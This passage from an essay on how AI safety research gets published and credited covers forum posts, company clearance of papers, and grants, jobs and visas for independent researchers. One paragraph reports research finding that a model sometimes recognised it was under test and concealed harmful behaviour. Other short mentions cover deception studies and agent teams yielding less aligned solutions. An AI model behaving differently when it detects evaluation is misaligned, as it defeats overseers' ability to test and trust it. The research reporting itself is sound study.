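Reviews of the field may miss work that appears only on a forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed AI safety research to show that it covers much more than the risk of human extinction. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, for papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They finished the search on 1 November 2023.

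The database search produced 2,666 unique papers. To catch influential work the databases had missed, the researchers also started from 11 well-known papers and followed the citations, which added another 117. After screening titles and abstracts, they read the remaining papers in full and excluded those that were not mainly about AI, did not aim to make AI safer, or applied only to a narrow use. This left 383 papers, about 14% of the total.

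Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum from their review by design, so forum posts could not enter it, although an influential preprint could through the citation search. They acknowledge this, call the two sites central platforms for some communities, and write that a truly comprehensive review would analyse them. Their decision was reasonable because a repeatable search needs a fixed database, and it would be hard to decide which of several thousand posts and comments count as research.

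The exclusion still affects how the field looks to readers of the review. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the type of risk they addressed. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data that makes a classifier less accurate, and the smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour. The two most representative papers in the smallest group were about how to build an agent that accepts correction and what happens when an agent can change its own code. These are typical Alignment Forum subjects, and a policymaker who read only the review might conclude that hardly anyone works on them.

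Some of this difference comes from the search terms, since "robust" is common in ordinary machine learning and was bound to bring in many papers about noisy data. Forum research might also look less important if someone reviewed it as strictly as the 383 papers. But forum researchers can't complain that a review ignored their evidence if they never published it where reviewers usually look.

### From post to paper

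Posts sometimes become papers. The commenter who wrote for both audiences had worked on two that did. One was about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim at it. This matters in alignment because an AI system trained to maximise a score may raise the score without doing what its makers wanted.

The commenter said that he and his co-authors had substantially rewritten and expanded the Goodhart material before it became what he called a "real" preprint. He and Issa Rice did the same for the other paper, on MIRI's research on designing highly reliable agents. He thought the effort was clearly worthwhile in both cases. The Goodhart paper gave people a stable document to cite, and readers in economics or machine learning could follow it without first learning alignment researchers' jargon.

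These examples show that posting first need not prevent formal publication. They are a poor guide to the usual success rate, because people remember the conversions that worked and authors are more likely to rewrite posts that readers already admire. Comments can also show an author that readers don't understand her argument, so she can rewrite it before a reviewer sees it.

One reader of Krueger's post suggested that someone could take on the job of turning the best forum research into papers. This specialist would learn arXiv's rules and the conventions of conference papers, so that each researcher would not have to interrupt their work to learn them. This would help the researchers who told Krueger that they did not know how to write papers. It would help less with posts that need new experiments, which only the original researchers may be able to run.

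### Career rules, or audience, speed and habit?

The people in Krueger's account talked about whom they wanted to reach, what they knew how to write and how busy they were. None mentioned tenure, rankings or a national assessment. This fits the idea that audience, speed and habit lead researchers to forums, but the evidence is thin. Krueger was condensing a few conversations to make an argument, and people don't always know or admit how much their careers influence them.

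Comparing forum researchers with academics suggests that career rules matter more than the conversations imply. The neuroscience-minded researcher observed that alignment researchers in computer science departments, including Krueger and the group at Berkeley, were constantly presenting their ideas to the machine learning community. These academics worry about many of the same risks as people who post only on forums, and some presumably expect powerful AI just as soon, but their universities expect them to write papers, and they do. Some of the difference must be selection, because people who like writing papers are more likely to stay in universities.

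University rules help explain why academics publish formally, but they explain much less about why other alignment researchers, who are mostly free of such rules, choose a forum. A post is the quickest way for these researchers to reach colleagues they respect, and they then keep posting out of habit. Someone who has never written a paper will find the first one slow and discouraging, and will probably go back to posting.

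Posting on the forum is still partly a career choice, because colleagues who read a post may later offer its author a job or recommend her for a grant. Her posts serve her career well as long as she stays among those readers. The commenter who wrote for both audiences was most concerned about people who never learn to write for anyone else. They may not notice the problem until they want to leave, when they could have five years of good posts but nothing that a university recognises as a publication.

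## Safety researchers employed by AI companies

Safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind need their employer's permission to share results, whereas researchers who post independently on LessWrong decide for themselves when a result is ready. In return, company researchers get high salaries and usually better access to advanced models, though Transformer reports that some have little more access than academics do. Some of their best work may stay inside the company, and much of the rest may appear only on its website.

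### Where company research appears

All three companies post safety research on their own websites and on arXiv, and their staff also submit papers to conferences. Anthropic runs two specialised sites. Its interpretability researchers publish long papers with interactive figures on the Transformer Circuits Thread, and its *Alignment Science Blog* covers how models behave and how to train them to behave better. The company also posts shorter summaries of some papers on its main website.

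Other safety research appears in system cards, which companies issue with new models to report the risks they tested for and what they found. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage counts the first several OpenAI system cards among the achievements of the teams he led. A system card may contain new experiments, but its main purpose is to explain one model, and it does not go through conference peer review.

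Two papers from the summer of 2026 show how much scrutiny research can receive when it appears on a company's own site. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model uses internally and could put into words but does not write down. A language model passes text through many layers of calculation. The researchers measured how a small change in one layer would alter the words the model produces later, averaged over 1,000 sample texts. They could then list the words the model was disposed to produce at each point.

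When researchers suppressed these internal concepts, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The method could also help with safety testing. Words such as "fake" sometimes showed that the model had recognised a test, and removing those concepts could expose harmful behaviour it had otherwise concealed.

The paper appeared on Transformer Circuits on 6 July 2026 without peer review by a journal or conference, but Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains comments from two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work, four researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious, and Neel Nanda, who leads a similar research team at Google DeepMind. Nanda also replicated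 some of the findings on an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discussed the draft with one of its authors, Jack Lindsey, in late May and early June. They objected that it did not show concepts entering the model's "workspace" suddenly, which the theory predicts happens in human brains. They also thought the workspace's apparent capacity of about 25 concepts was high, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four. The Anthropic team added new analyses, in which the later layers settled quickly on one interpretation of ambiguous input and the 25 or so concepts seemed to form only about six coherent ideas.

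Good referees ask for this kind of extra work, and these two did it within about six weeks, much less time than NeurIPS takes to reach a decision. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and they could not reject the paper. Dehaene and Naccache were also assessing evidence for their own theory. Nanda's replication is more reassuring because he works for a competitor.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents can do some alignment research themselves (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program and posted it on the Alignment Science Blog, which is not peer-reviewed. For each of ten problems, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and testing them on small open-weight models. The best methods reduced all ten problems and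 also worked on tests the agents had not seen.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas for seven of the problems from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic says in its summary that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues avoid calling this a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A conference reviewer might well have asked for that caveat, but readers of a company blog depend on the authors to include it.

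Chen gives a New York University email address for correspondence, so at least one author may someday need a university to recognise the paper. The authors could still submit it to a conference.

### How a company clears a paper

Company researchers used to have more freedom. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side of the company, and that this would probably be harder now. Around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish, as they turned more of their research into products.

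Most available accounts of how companies clear papers for publication come from former employees or people who spoke anonymously. Contented employees have less reason to talk to journalists, and the accounts describe more than one company, but they still give a fair idea of the clearance process.

Suppose the researcher who found that harmless training can undo refusals now works at one of these companies. The need for clearance can affect her choice of projects before she runs any experiments. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that people avoid projects they do not expect to get cleared, because they wonder "Why would I pour all this time into it?" If the researcher drops a project for this reason, the company will have no record of refusing it.

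Once a safety researcher at an AI company has drafted a paper, she has to persuade her colleagues that the company should publish it. At Google DeepMind this often meant convincing several staff members, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind research scientists.

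People outside the research team then read the draft. The former OpenAI employee remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything that could make the company look bad. Most of their comments were about appearances, not whether the research was correct. An author could therefore spend weeks answering reviewers without improving the science or getting anything to put on a CV.

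The company can approve the paper, ask for changes, delay it or block it. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which draws on the same *Financial Times* report, adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely. If the embargo had covered our researcher's finding from April 2026, she could not have posted a preprint until October. If it had also barred conference submissions, she would have missed the main NeurIPS deadline in May and the workshop deadline in late August.

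The choice of model can also affect whether a company releases a paper. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that would help competitors or make its own Gemini model look bad. According to ITdaily, DeepMind also blocked some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. Our researcher could therefore have trouble publishing whether she removed refusals from Gemini or from a rival model. Her safest choice would be a small open-weight model, though she would learn less about the most capable systems.

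A determined researcher can sometimes publish anyway. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend machine learning systems, left DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years at Google. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he says he managed to publish at DeepMind only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say." He says that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and he blames DeepMind's leadership, not his immediate managers. A new employee without his reputation would take a much bigger risk by ignoring the rules.

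DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that it still shared a lot of research, though it acknowledged that its policy had changed. It continued to publish about safety. Within a week of the report, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed a DeepMind paper on supervising AI systems that might exceed human intelligence and could arrive by 2030 (*Import AI 407*, Clark, 2025). He asked readers to imagine Ford publishing a paper about cars as adversaries. DeepMind was evidently willing to release some alarming papers, but a general discussion of future risks does not reveal Gemini's secrets or make it look worse than its rivals.

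The commercial pressure doesn't seem to have eased since. Fortune (2026) interviewed current and former staff and found that DeepMind was more tightly organised around improving and selling Gemini. Some researchers felt this focus was displacing open-ended science.

Miles Brundage helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy. He left the company in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as an adviser on preparing for advanced AI. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing, but he found it hard to write about everything he considered important because so many people now reviewed OpenAI's work from so many angles. He wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry.

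OpenAI's economists later made similar complaints. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a *WIRED* report in which four people said the company had become hesitant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. According to Windows Central, one of those who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI".

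OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, dismissed the criticism in an internal memo. Gizmodo notes that the company's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, reports to its chief global affairs officer. The economists therefore ultimately answer to someone whose job is to look after the company's public position, though this does not prove that anybody suppressed a result.

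Senior people can also discourage criticism informally. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. An employee who heard about this might reasonably have hesitated to propose a similar paper.

### Reasons for holding research back

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that a paper on defending a model can help attackers get around the defence. They think this is a bigger problem for some robustness research, which tries to make models behave well under attack or in unfamiliar situations, than for interpretability. Our researcher's finding carries this risk because readers could use it to remove a model's refusals. Her employer could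 fairly ask her to delay publication while it warned other developers, or to leave out the exact method.

Competition is another reason not to publish, since research that makes a model safer can also make it more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, began as a safety technique and became a way of making chatbots more helpful. A company that publishes such a technique gives it to its rivals, and possibly to foreign governments. Delaney and colleagues also mention that companies may not want to go through the process of writing a paper. Some people who post only on LessWrong probably avoid papers for the same reason.

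Carlini thinks research on the security of machine learning should be open by default, because no single organisation will be able to work everything out. He believed Anthropic broadly agreed. As he understood it, the company kept its methods for training models and designing products private, but published safety research because everyone needs to be safe. But he wrote this before he started working there, and he admitted that he had received special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances.

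A security risk often justifies delaying publication or leaving out details, while a commercial advantage may give a company reason to keep a result secret for years. Avoiding embarrassment is a much worse reason, but outsiders can't easily tell when a company is using security as an excuse. The former OpenAI employee's account suggests that appearances mattered a good deal. A former researcher at the company also told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

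### What the companies published from 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues counted the safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search arXiv for papers with relevant words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best based on its title and abstract, and read more of the paper when they were unsure. A coding error made them miss some papers at first, and their corrected version, from September 2024, includes 80.

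| Area of research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving training from human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Designing systems to be safe from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately creating misaligned models to study | 1 | 1% |
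| Safety among several interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

They also considered whether a company might do each kind of research to improve its reputation, comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Training from human feedback can make a chatbot both less offensive and more helpful, which helps explain why it was the largest category. Employees who propose such projects can probably win support even from managers who care little about long-term risks.

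The count does not distinguish between what companies study and what they allow their staff to publish. There may be many interpretability papers because the companies do a lot of interpretability research, or partly because those papers are easier to get approved for publication. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out unpublished work, and research that companies share in forms other than papers, could be a significant limitation. They did not report how many of the 80 papers had passed peer review.

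They expected companies to gain little extra incentive to work on deliberately misaligned models, interacting AI systems or systems designed to be safe from the start, and suggested that these areas might progress slowly without outside support. The figure of zero for interacting systems is out of date, because the Alignment Science Blog has since published a study in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. Gurnee and colleagues also tested their method on two models that had learned misaligned behaviour in training. These are only two examples from one company, so the broader prediction may still have been right.

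A company can also change its priorities while a researcher is building a career around them. When Transformer published its article, Google DeepMind had just announced that it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. After such a change, a specialist who has published little may struggle to continue the same research elsewhere.

### What earns a job or a promotion

A company needs outside reviewers less than a university does, because managers can look at an employee's code, experiments and internal reports. They can also reward work that no journal would accept. Brundage joined OpenAI as a research scientist and became head of policy research, then senior adviser. When he left, he said he was proud that his teams had started the company's outside testing programme, produced its early system cards and published influential research. He was not describing OpenAI's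 promotion criteria, but the first two achievements would be hard to include in an academic's list of publications.

Papers still help people show what they know. For their comparison with AI agents, Chen and colleagues looked for human researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten problems. They did not mention peer review. The work was for up to eight hours at $150 an hour, not a permanent job, but a hiring manager might use a paper in much the same way.

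When Carlini described joining Anthropic, he did not mention any publication requirement. He spent more than twenty hours talking to people there, from co-founders to junior researchers, mainly to find out whether they cared about the same safety problems and would let him work on them. His case is unusual because he already had a strong publication record and could largely choose his employer. An unknown applicant would have to do more to prove her ability, and a preprint with working code would probably help her more than an acceptance for a paper that nobody at the company had read.

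After a safety researcher is hired, other rewards may matter more. ITdaily reports that DeepMind teams working on commercial Gemini products got more resources than teams doing research. This gives researchers a reason to work on products even if their managers never tell them to. The staff who spoke to Fortune about recent departures mentioned large cash offers from rivals, the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they go public, low morale, and frustration about Google's position in the AI race.

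Automation may also change what companies value. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of their AI research agents at about $4 an hour, not counting the computing needed to train models. They suggest that people should build the benchmarks, let the agents search for promising methods and then refine the best ones. If companies adopt this approach, they could value a researcher more for designing a good test than for trying many methods.

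But employees may worry about losing the right to publish. One researcher told the *Financial Times* that losing it could kill a researcher's career. This seems exaggerated for someone who plans to stay at AI companies, where former colleagues can vouch for her. The fear is more realistic for someone who may want to become a professor.

### Taking company work to a university

Suppose our researcher leaves after four years. She has one NeurIPS paper, two papers on the company's blog, her name on a system card with a hundred authors, and three internal reports. Any computer science department will understand the NeurIPS paper. The blog papers are public, but she should ask the company to let her post them on arXiv before she leaves, so that access to them does not depend on its website.

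A researcher's contribution to the system card is harder to assess. Giving her full credit would overstate her contribution, but dividing credit equally among a hundred contributors would give her a hundredth even if she designed the most important test. A famous model's name may impress a search committee at first, but the committee will still want to know what she did.

Papers by smaller teams can make each person's role clearer. Liang (2026), in slides about the workspace paper, lists its 16 authors and shows that three, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and Jack Lindsey, are marked as core contributors. Lindsey's name comes last, so a reader who looked only at the order might misjudge his role. The marks don't explain what each person did, though. On a system card, our researcher would benefit from a note saying which tests she designed, and she could ask a former manager to confirm it in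 a letter. It would be better still if the company agreed to publish her part as a separate paper with three or four authors.

A safety researcher who applies for an academic job after four years at an AI company may be unable to show the hiring committee her internal reports, which normally belong to the company. Her former colleagues may also be unable to describe confidential results in their recommendation letters. They could say she was excellent, but the committee could not check this against her work. If the reports took up most of her four years, she may look less productive than a postdoc who spent the same time writing papers.

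A researcher who plans to leave a company should try to get any important work cleared for release before she resigns, because afterwards she may have no manager to push for it. If a paper is under embargo, she could plan her applications around its release. The company may still decide not to publish it, in which case she would have to run a similar experiment using public information, if her contract allowed it, or start a new project.

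Carlini briefly considered applying for a faculty position when he left DeepMind. He chose Anthropic mainly because he thought he could have more influence at a company that trains large models. He also believed he was better at technical work than at advising others, and he would have wanted to commit to a university for at least two or three years. He did not mention a lack of publications, but he had found ways to keep publishing at DeepMind, so his case is weak evidence of how universities would treat a researcher whose employer had blocked her papers.

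Brundage had a doctorate and had worked as a postdoc at Oxford before he joined OpenAI. When he left, he planned to start or join a nonprofit where he could combine research with advocacy. This would let him regain the freedom to publish without taking a university post.

### Does a famous employer make up for missing papers?

Within AI safety, experience at a leading company can often make up for a lack of publications when a researcher changes jobs. It shows that a selective employer hired her, and she will probably know people at other organisations who can recommend her. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has a founder and several researchers who came from such companies, according to Transformer. Jacob Hilton left OpenAI and went on to run the Alignment Research Center. These examples show that the move is possible, though some of these people also had good publication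 records.

Universities are less likely to accept a famous employer as a substitute for formal publications. A search committee may take an applicant from Anthropic or DeepMind more seriously, and a department may want her experience with large models. But the employer's name will not help much with a college committee that wants peer-reviewed work. The name probably helps most in getting an interview, where she can explain research that the search committee would otherwise have overlooked.

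A company's name can also make readers suspicious. Brundage wrote that working at OpenAI affected how people perceived his statements, and that people often dismissed industry warnings about rapid progress as hype. Readers have similar reason to be cautious when a company reports that its own model is safe. Outside reviewers could reassure them, so a company researcher writing about her employer's products may need peer review more than an academic does.

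Famous companies can also get expert attention that few independent researchers could expect. Dehaene and Naccache called the finding by Gurnee and colleagues "a landmark in consciousness research", and their detailed comments are now public. A core contributor could quote their praise in a university application, and a committee might find it more persuasive than acceptance by three anonymous reviewers. It would help the other authors less, because Dehaene and Naccache praise the paper without saying who did what.

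A researcher who may want to return to a university should ask about publication before she accepts a company job. She probably won't get the assurances Carlini got, but she can ask her future team how long clearance takes and which of its recent papers went to a conference.

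## Independent researchers applying for grants, jobs and visas

An independent researcher can publish without anyone's permission and faces no tenure committee, but her money runs out more often than a professor's, and each time someone has to decide whether her work deserves more funding. Suppose the researcher who found that training a model on harmless data can undo its refusals paid for the experiment with her savings. By November 2026 she has a LessWrong post about it, a preprint on arXiv and a short paper accepted by a NeurIPS workshop. She could apply for a grant, a fellowship or nonprofit job, a doctorate, or a visa to work abroad, and the people assessing each type of application would value these three items differently.

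### Grants from private funders

Coefficient Giving is the obvious funder to try first, but none of its open calls quite fits her. In mid-November 2026, its *Apply for Funding* listed AI-related programmes for people changing careers, events, founders of new organisations and projects that build up the field, but none for an individual who only wanted to run another experiment. She can still send a proposal, though Coefficient Giving rarely funds unsolicited ones and finds most of its grants itself. Her best hope is that someone on its staff has already read her work, and her forum post may be more likely to have reached them than her workshop paper.

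She would have had an easier time in early 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) announced plans to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest and could expect an answer within two weeks. Those who passed this stage sent a proposal with research plans, a timeline, a budget and details of how they would organise the work. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would probably be enough. A preprint would have helped her mainly by showing that she could carry out the next experiment, and a clear forum post with code could have done much the same.

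Coefficient Giving also had strong preferences about subject in that call. It listed 21 research areas, marked its favourites, and set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Someone who writes conceptual posts for the Alignment Forum would have been at a disadvantage even if a journal had accepted the posts. Funders, like conference reviewers, can push researchers towards neat experiments.

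Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is still open, and accepts applicants from any country. It supports graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and postdocs, among other things. Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a short budget, a two-page CV and any academic transcripts. Coefficient Giving aims to reply within six weeks, sometimes after a brief interview. It does not require publications or a host institution, but it wants evidence that applicants have thought carefully about how their plans could reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. The word limits leave applicants little room to explain why a forum post was important.

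One past recipient, Alexandra Souly, was a software engineer at Microsoft when she won her grant. It paid for a master's degree at University College London, where she co-authored a NeurIPS workshop paper. She then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, co-wrote a widely used test of how well models resist attempts to get around their safeguards, and joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Her papers came after the grant, which shows that the programme will back someone before she has a research record. Coefficient Giving picked her story for its website, so it is weak evidence of how recipients usually fare.

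A researcher who wants to run an organisation can ask for much more. Under Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for new AI safety organisations, an individual who has not yet set up a legal entity can get between $200,000 and $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, promising candidates submit a proposal covering their track record, relevant abilities and vision. Research expertise in machine learning counts in their favour, but so does having started a company or being a good judge of talent.

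For years, the usual funder for independent AI safety researchers was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds, a grantmaking project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, says the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was therefore roughly $42,000, enough to support one person for several months. The LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it.

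Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explains its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Other funders had started making similar grants, and he and his colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable. Unusual grants, including some to individuals, also took disproportionate time and created legal risks for the Centre. He found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to suit what the Centre could handle. An independent researcher can therefore lose a grant because paying her would take too much time or create legal risk, even if the funder likes her research.

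Parikh wanted to preserve a well-known place where individuals could apply at any time "without needing an introduction". The LTFF's successor, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, is meant to provide one. It offers early-stage grants to individuals and organisations, typically between $10,000 and $150,000, including for technical research. The fund started with about $1 million, which would pay for only about 24 grants of the LTFF's average size, though it is trying to raise more. Lundin recognises that applicants who wait too long for an answer may take a safer option, such as a PhD. He has promised quarterly reports on what the fund supports and why, with the first due before the end of 2026. These might eventually show how much unreviewed work counts in the fund's decisions.

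Much of the LTFF's remaining money is going through a new platform, which Oliver Habryka, who also runs LessWrong, describes in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Applicants fill in four required sections and can organise their answers to the first three however they like. A screening team reads each application. Evaluators then rank the projects they would fund, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them. If one donor would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second pays the remaining $50,000.

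The evaluators don't have to follow a set scoring scheme. One of them could give our researcher's forum post as much credit as a NeurIPS paper without anybody else's agreement. But evaluators don't have to read every application, so her post might get no credit because nobody with the right expertise looked at it. Habryka expected donors to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round, which closed on 22 August 2026. If our researcher applies in November, she should hear by about 22 January, unless a grantor with a separate budget pays her sooner.

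### When the funder is a government

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and charities. The programme awards up to £1 million per grant, and its first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000. That is more than ten times the LTFF's average grant.

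The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limits eligibility to researchers based at academic institutions, nonprofits and for-profit organisations, which excludes someone who works alone. She could ask a university or nonprofit to host the project, or perhaps set up a company, which would have to pass the Institute's checks. Her company would not count as an academic institution, because the Institute's *The Alignment Project* reserves that term for institutions that can receive money from their own country's research funding agency.

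The Institute also pays monthly in arrears, after the researcher has reported on her milestones, and considers paying in advance only in exceptional circumstances. A university can easily cover her salary until the money arrives, but if she applies through her own company and it has no other income, she would have to live on her savings again.

The UK AI Security Institute welcomed applicants who had never worked on alignment, so an outsider did not need a string of alignment papers. But she did need a host organisation. According to the Institute's *How to apply*, the first round was open for only six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September 2025. A researcher who already had a co-author at a university could probably have arranged a host in that time, but someone with no contacts might well have failed.

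| Funding | Intended for | Usual size | Does an individual need an organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, career funding | Study, internships and career changes | Depends on the applicant's budget | No |
| Project Tailwind, first stage | Developing a new organisation | $200,000 to $2 million | No |
| Transformative AI Fund | New projects | $10,000 to $150,000 | No |
| Lightcone Commons | Whatever its donors choose | No fixed range | No; it can provide a charitable sponsor |
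| Alignment Project | Alignment and control research | Up to £1 million | Yes |

None of these funders requires a peer-reviewed paper in its published terms. Larger grants require either an institution to receive the money or a plausible plan to build one.

### Fellowships and jobs at nonprofits

A fellowship can give an independent researcher a mentor and an affiliation that others in the field recognise. The best-known programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with experienced ones. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years and that the programme's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. An applicant can't infer her own chances from the overall rate, because mentors want different things and some attract far more applicants than others.

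Coefficient Giving's technical safety staff mentor one group of MATS fellows. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists clear communication, critical thinking, good judgement and the ability to take charge of a project as requirements. It also lists relevant experience, including co-authoring papers, taking part in earlier mentorship programmes and working at a safety organisation. Our researcher's preprint should help with co-authorship, and a good forum post is evidence of clear communication. But she is applying partly because she has never had a mentor or worked at a safety organisation, which puts her at a disadvantage to applicants who have already been through a programme.

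Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR can test applicants directly. Apollo, for instance, has advertised research jobs with a take-home test and technical interviews based on the work the job involves. A preprint with working code can help an applicant reach the test, but after that, their answers should matter more than whether their earlier work appeared at a workshop or on a forum.

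People already in the field also have other ways to get hired. METR has hired former staff of two funders, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, and of 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. They may have been the best applicants, since their previous employers also select staff carefully, but an outsider with the same ability would have had fewer chances to show it to METR before applying.

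A year of independence with a preprint at the end should be easier for our researcher to explain to an employer than five years of it. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, an online discussion with the fund's managers, one participant thought long-term independent research seemed much worse than working for an organisation, especially for anyone who might want a traditional career later. Someone else replied that the founders of existing safety organisations had managed without AI safety mentors, and that independent researchers now had more support than those founders did. The founders' success shows that it can be done, but we hear little about the people who tried at the same time and gave up.

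### Applying for a doctorate

Doctoral programmes in machine learning usually ask for transcripts, a research statement and letters of recommendation. They rarely require a publication, but competition can make one useful. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that AI safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science and that academia had no shortage of students.

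There is little public evidence on how much a paper improves an applicant's chances. Comparing applicants with and without papers would exaggerate the effect, because students who publish have often worked with a good supervisor who writes them a strong letter. An independent researcher may have a paper but no such letter. She can partly solve this by working with an academic co-author or a fellowship mentor, who can describe what she did and how she handled problems.

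A professor who might supervise her can also read the preprint. If the professor works on similar problems, the lack of a journal acceptance matters little, and even a four-page workshop paper may lead to a useful conversation. A forum post can do the same with a professor who reads LessWrong. With other professors, it is better to link to the preprint and not mention the post's karma.

An applicant's topic affects how many professors might supervise her. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students' need for advisers had helped push academics in natural language processing into mechanistic interpretability. Someone applying to work in that area therefore has more possible supervisors than she would have had a few years earlier. An applicant who wants to write about how a superintelligent system might reason about itself will probably find fewer.

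Funding can also help, although students still need to be admitted. Coefficient Giving's career funding covers doctoral study, and students can apply before they know which universities will accept them. Coefficient Giving will also consider students whose existing funding restricts their research or requires them to teach. A student with her own funding may find it easier to work on an unfashionable problem, since her supervisor does not have to pay for the work from a grant meant for something else.

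### What counts for a visa

The immigration officers who judge research are not researchers themselves, so the wording of the rules matters more for visas than for grants or jobs. The United States has two routes for people with "extraordinary ability" in science. The O-1A is a temporary visa, and an American employer or agent has to petition for it. The EB-1A leads to permanent residence, and a researcher can petition for herself. An applicant without a major international prize has to meet at least three of eight criteria for the O-1A, or at least three of ten for the EB-1A. Both lists include writing scholarly articles and judging the work of others.

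The O-1A requires the articles to have appeared in "professional journals, or other major media". The EB-1A wording also allows major trade publications. Neither regulation mentions peer review. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that decides these cases, says it accepts, for example, published presentations at nationally or internationally recognised conferences. A paper from the main NeurIPS conference clearly fits this example, but for much of an alignment researcher's other work, the officer has to decide whether it qualifies.

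| Evidence | Does it meet the wording? |
|---|---|
| Main conference paper | Yes, as a scholarly article |
| Non-archival workshop paper | Uncertain: the conference is well known, but its proceedings do not include the paper |
| Preprint | Uncertain: she would have to argue that arXiv is a professional publication or major medium |
| Forum post | Probably not as a scholarly article |
| Reviews written for a conference or workshop | Yes, as judging others' work, if she can prove that she did them |

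Reviewing papers is an unusually convenient way for an independent researcher to meet a visa criterion. The regulations do not require the venue to be archival. NeurIPS workshops need many reviewers, so a workshop author has a good chance of being asked. The organisers' confirmation that she completed her reviews is worth keeping, because an invitation alone does not prove that she did them.

Her forum post may be more useful under another criterion on both lists, original contributions of major significance, which does not depend on where the work appeared. As in a tenure case, letters from engineers who changed their methods after reading the post would help, and so would citations to the preprint. A letter that only calls her brilliant would be much weaker, particularly if a friend wrote it.

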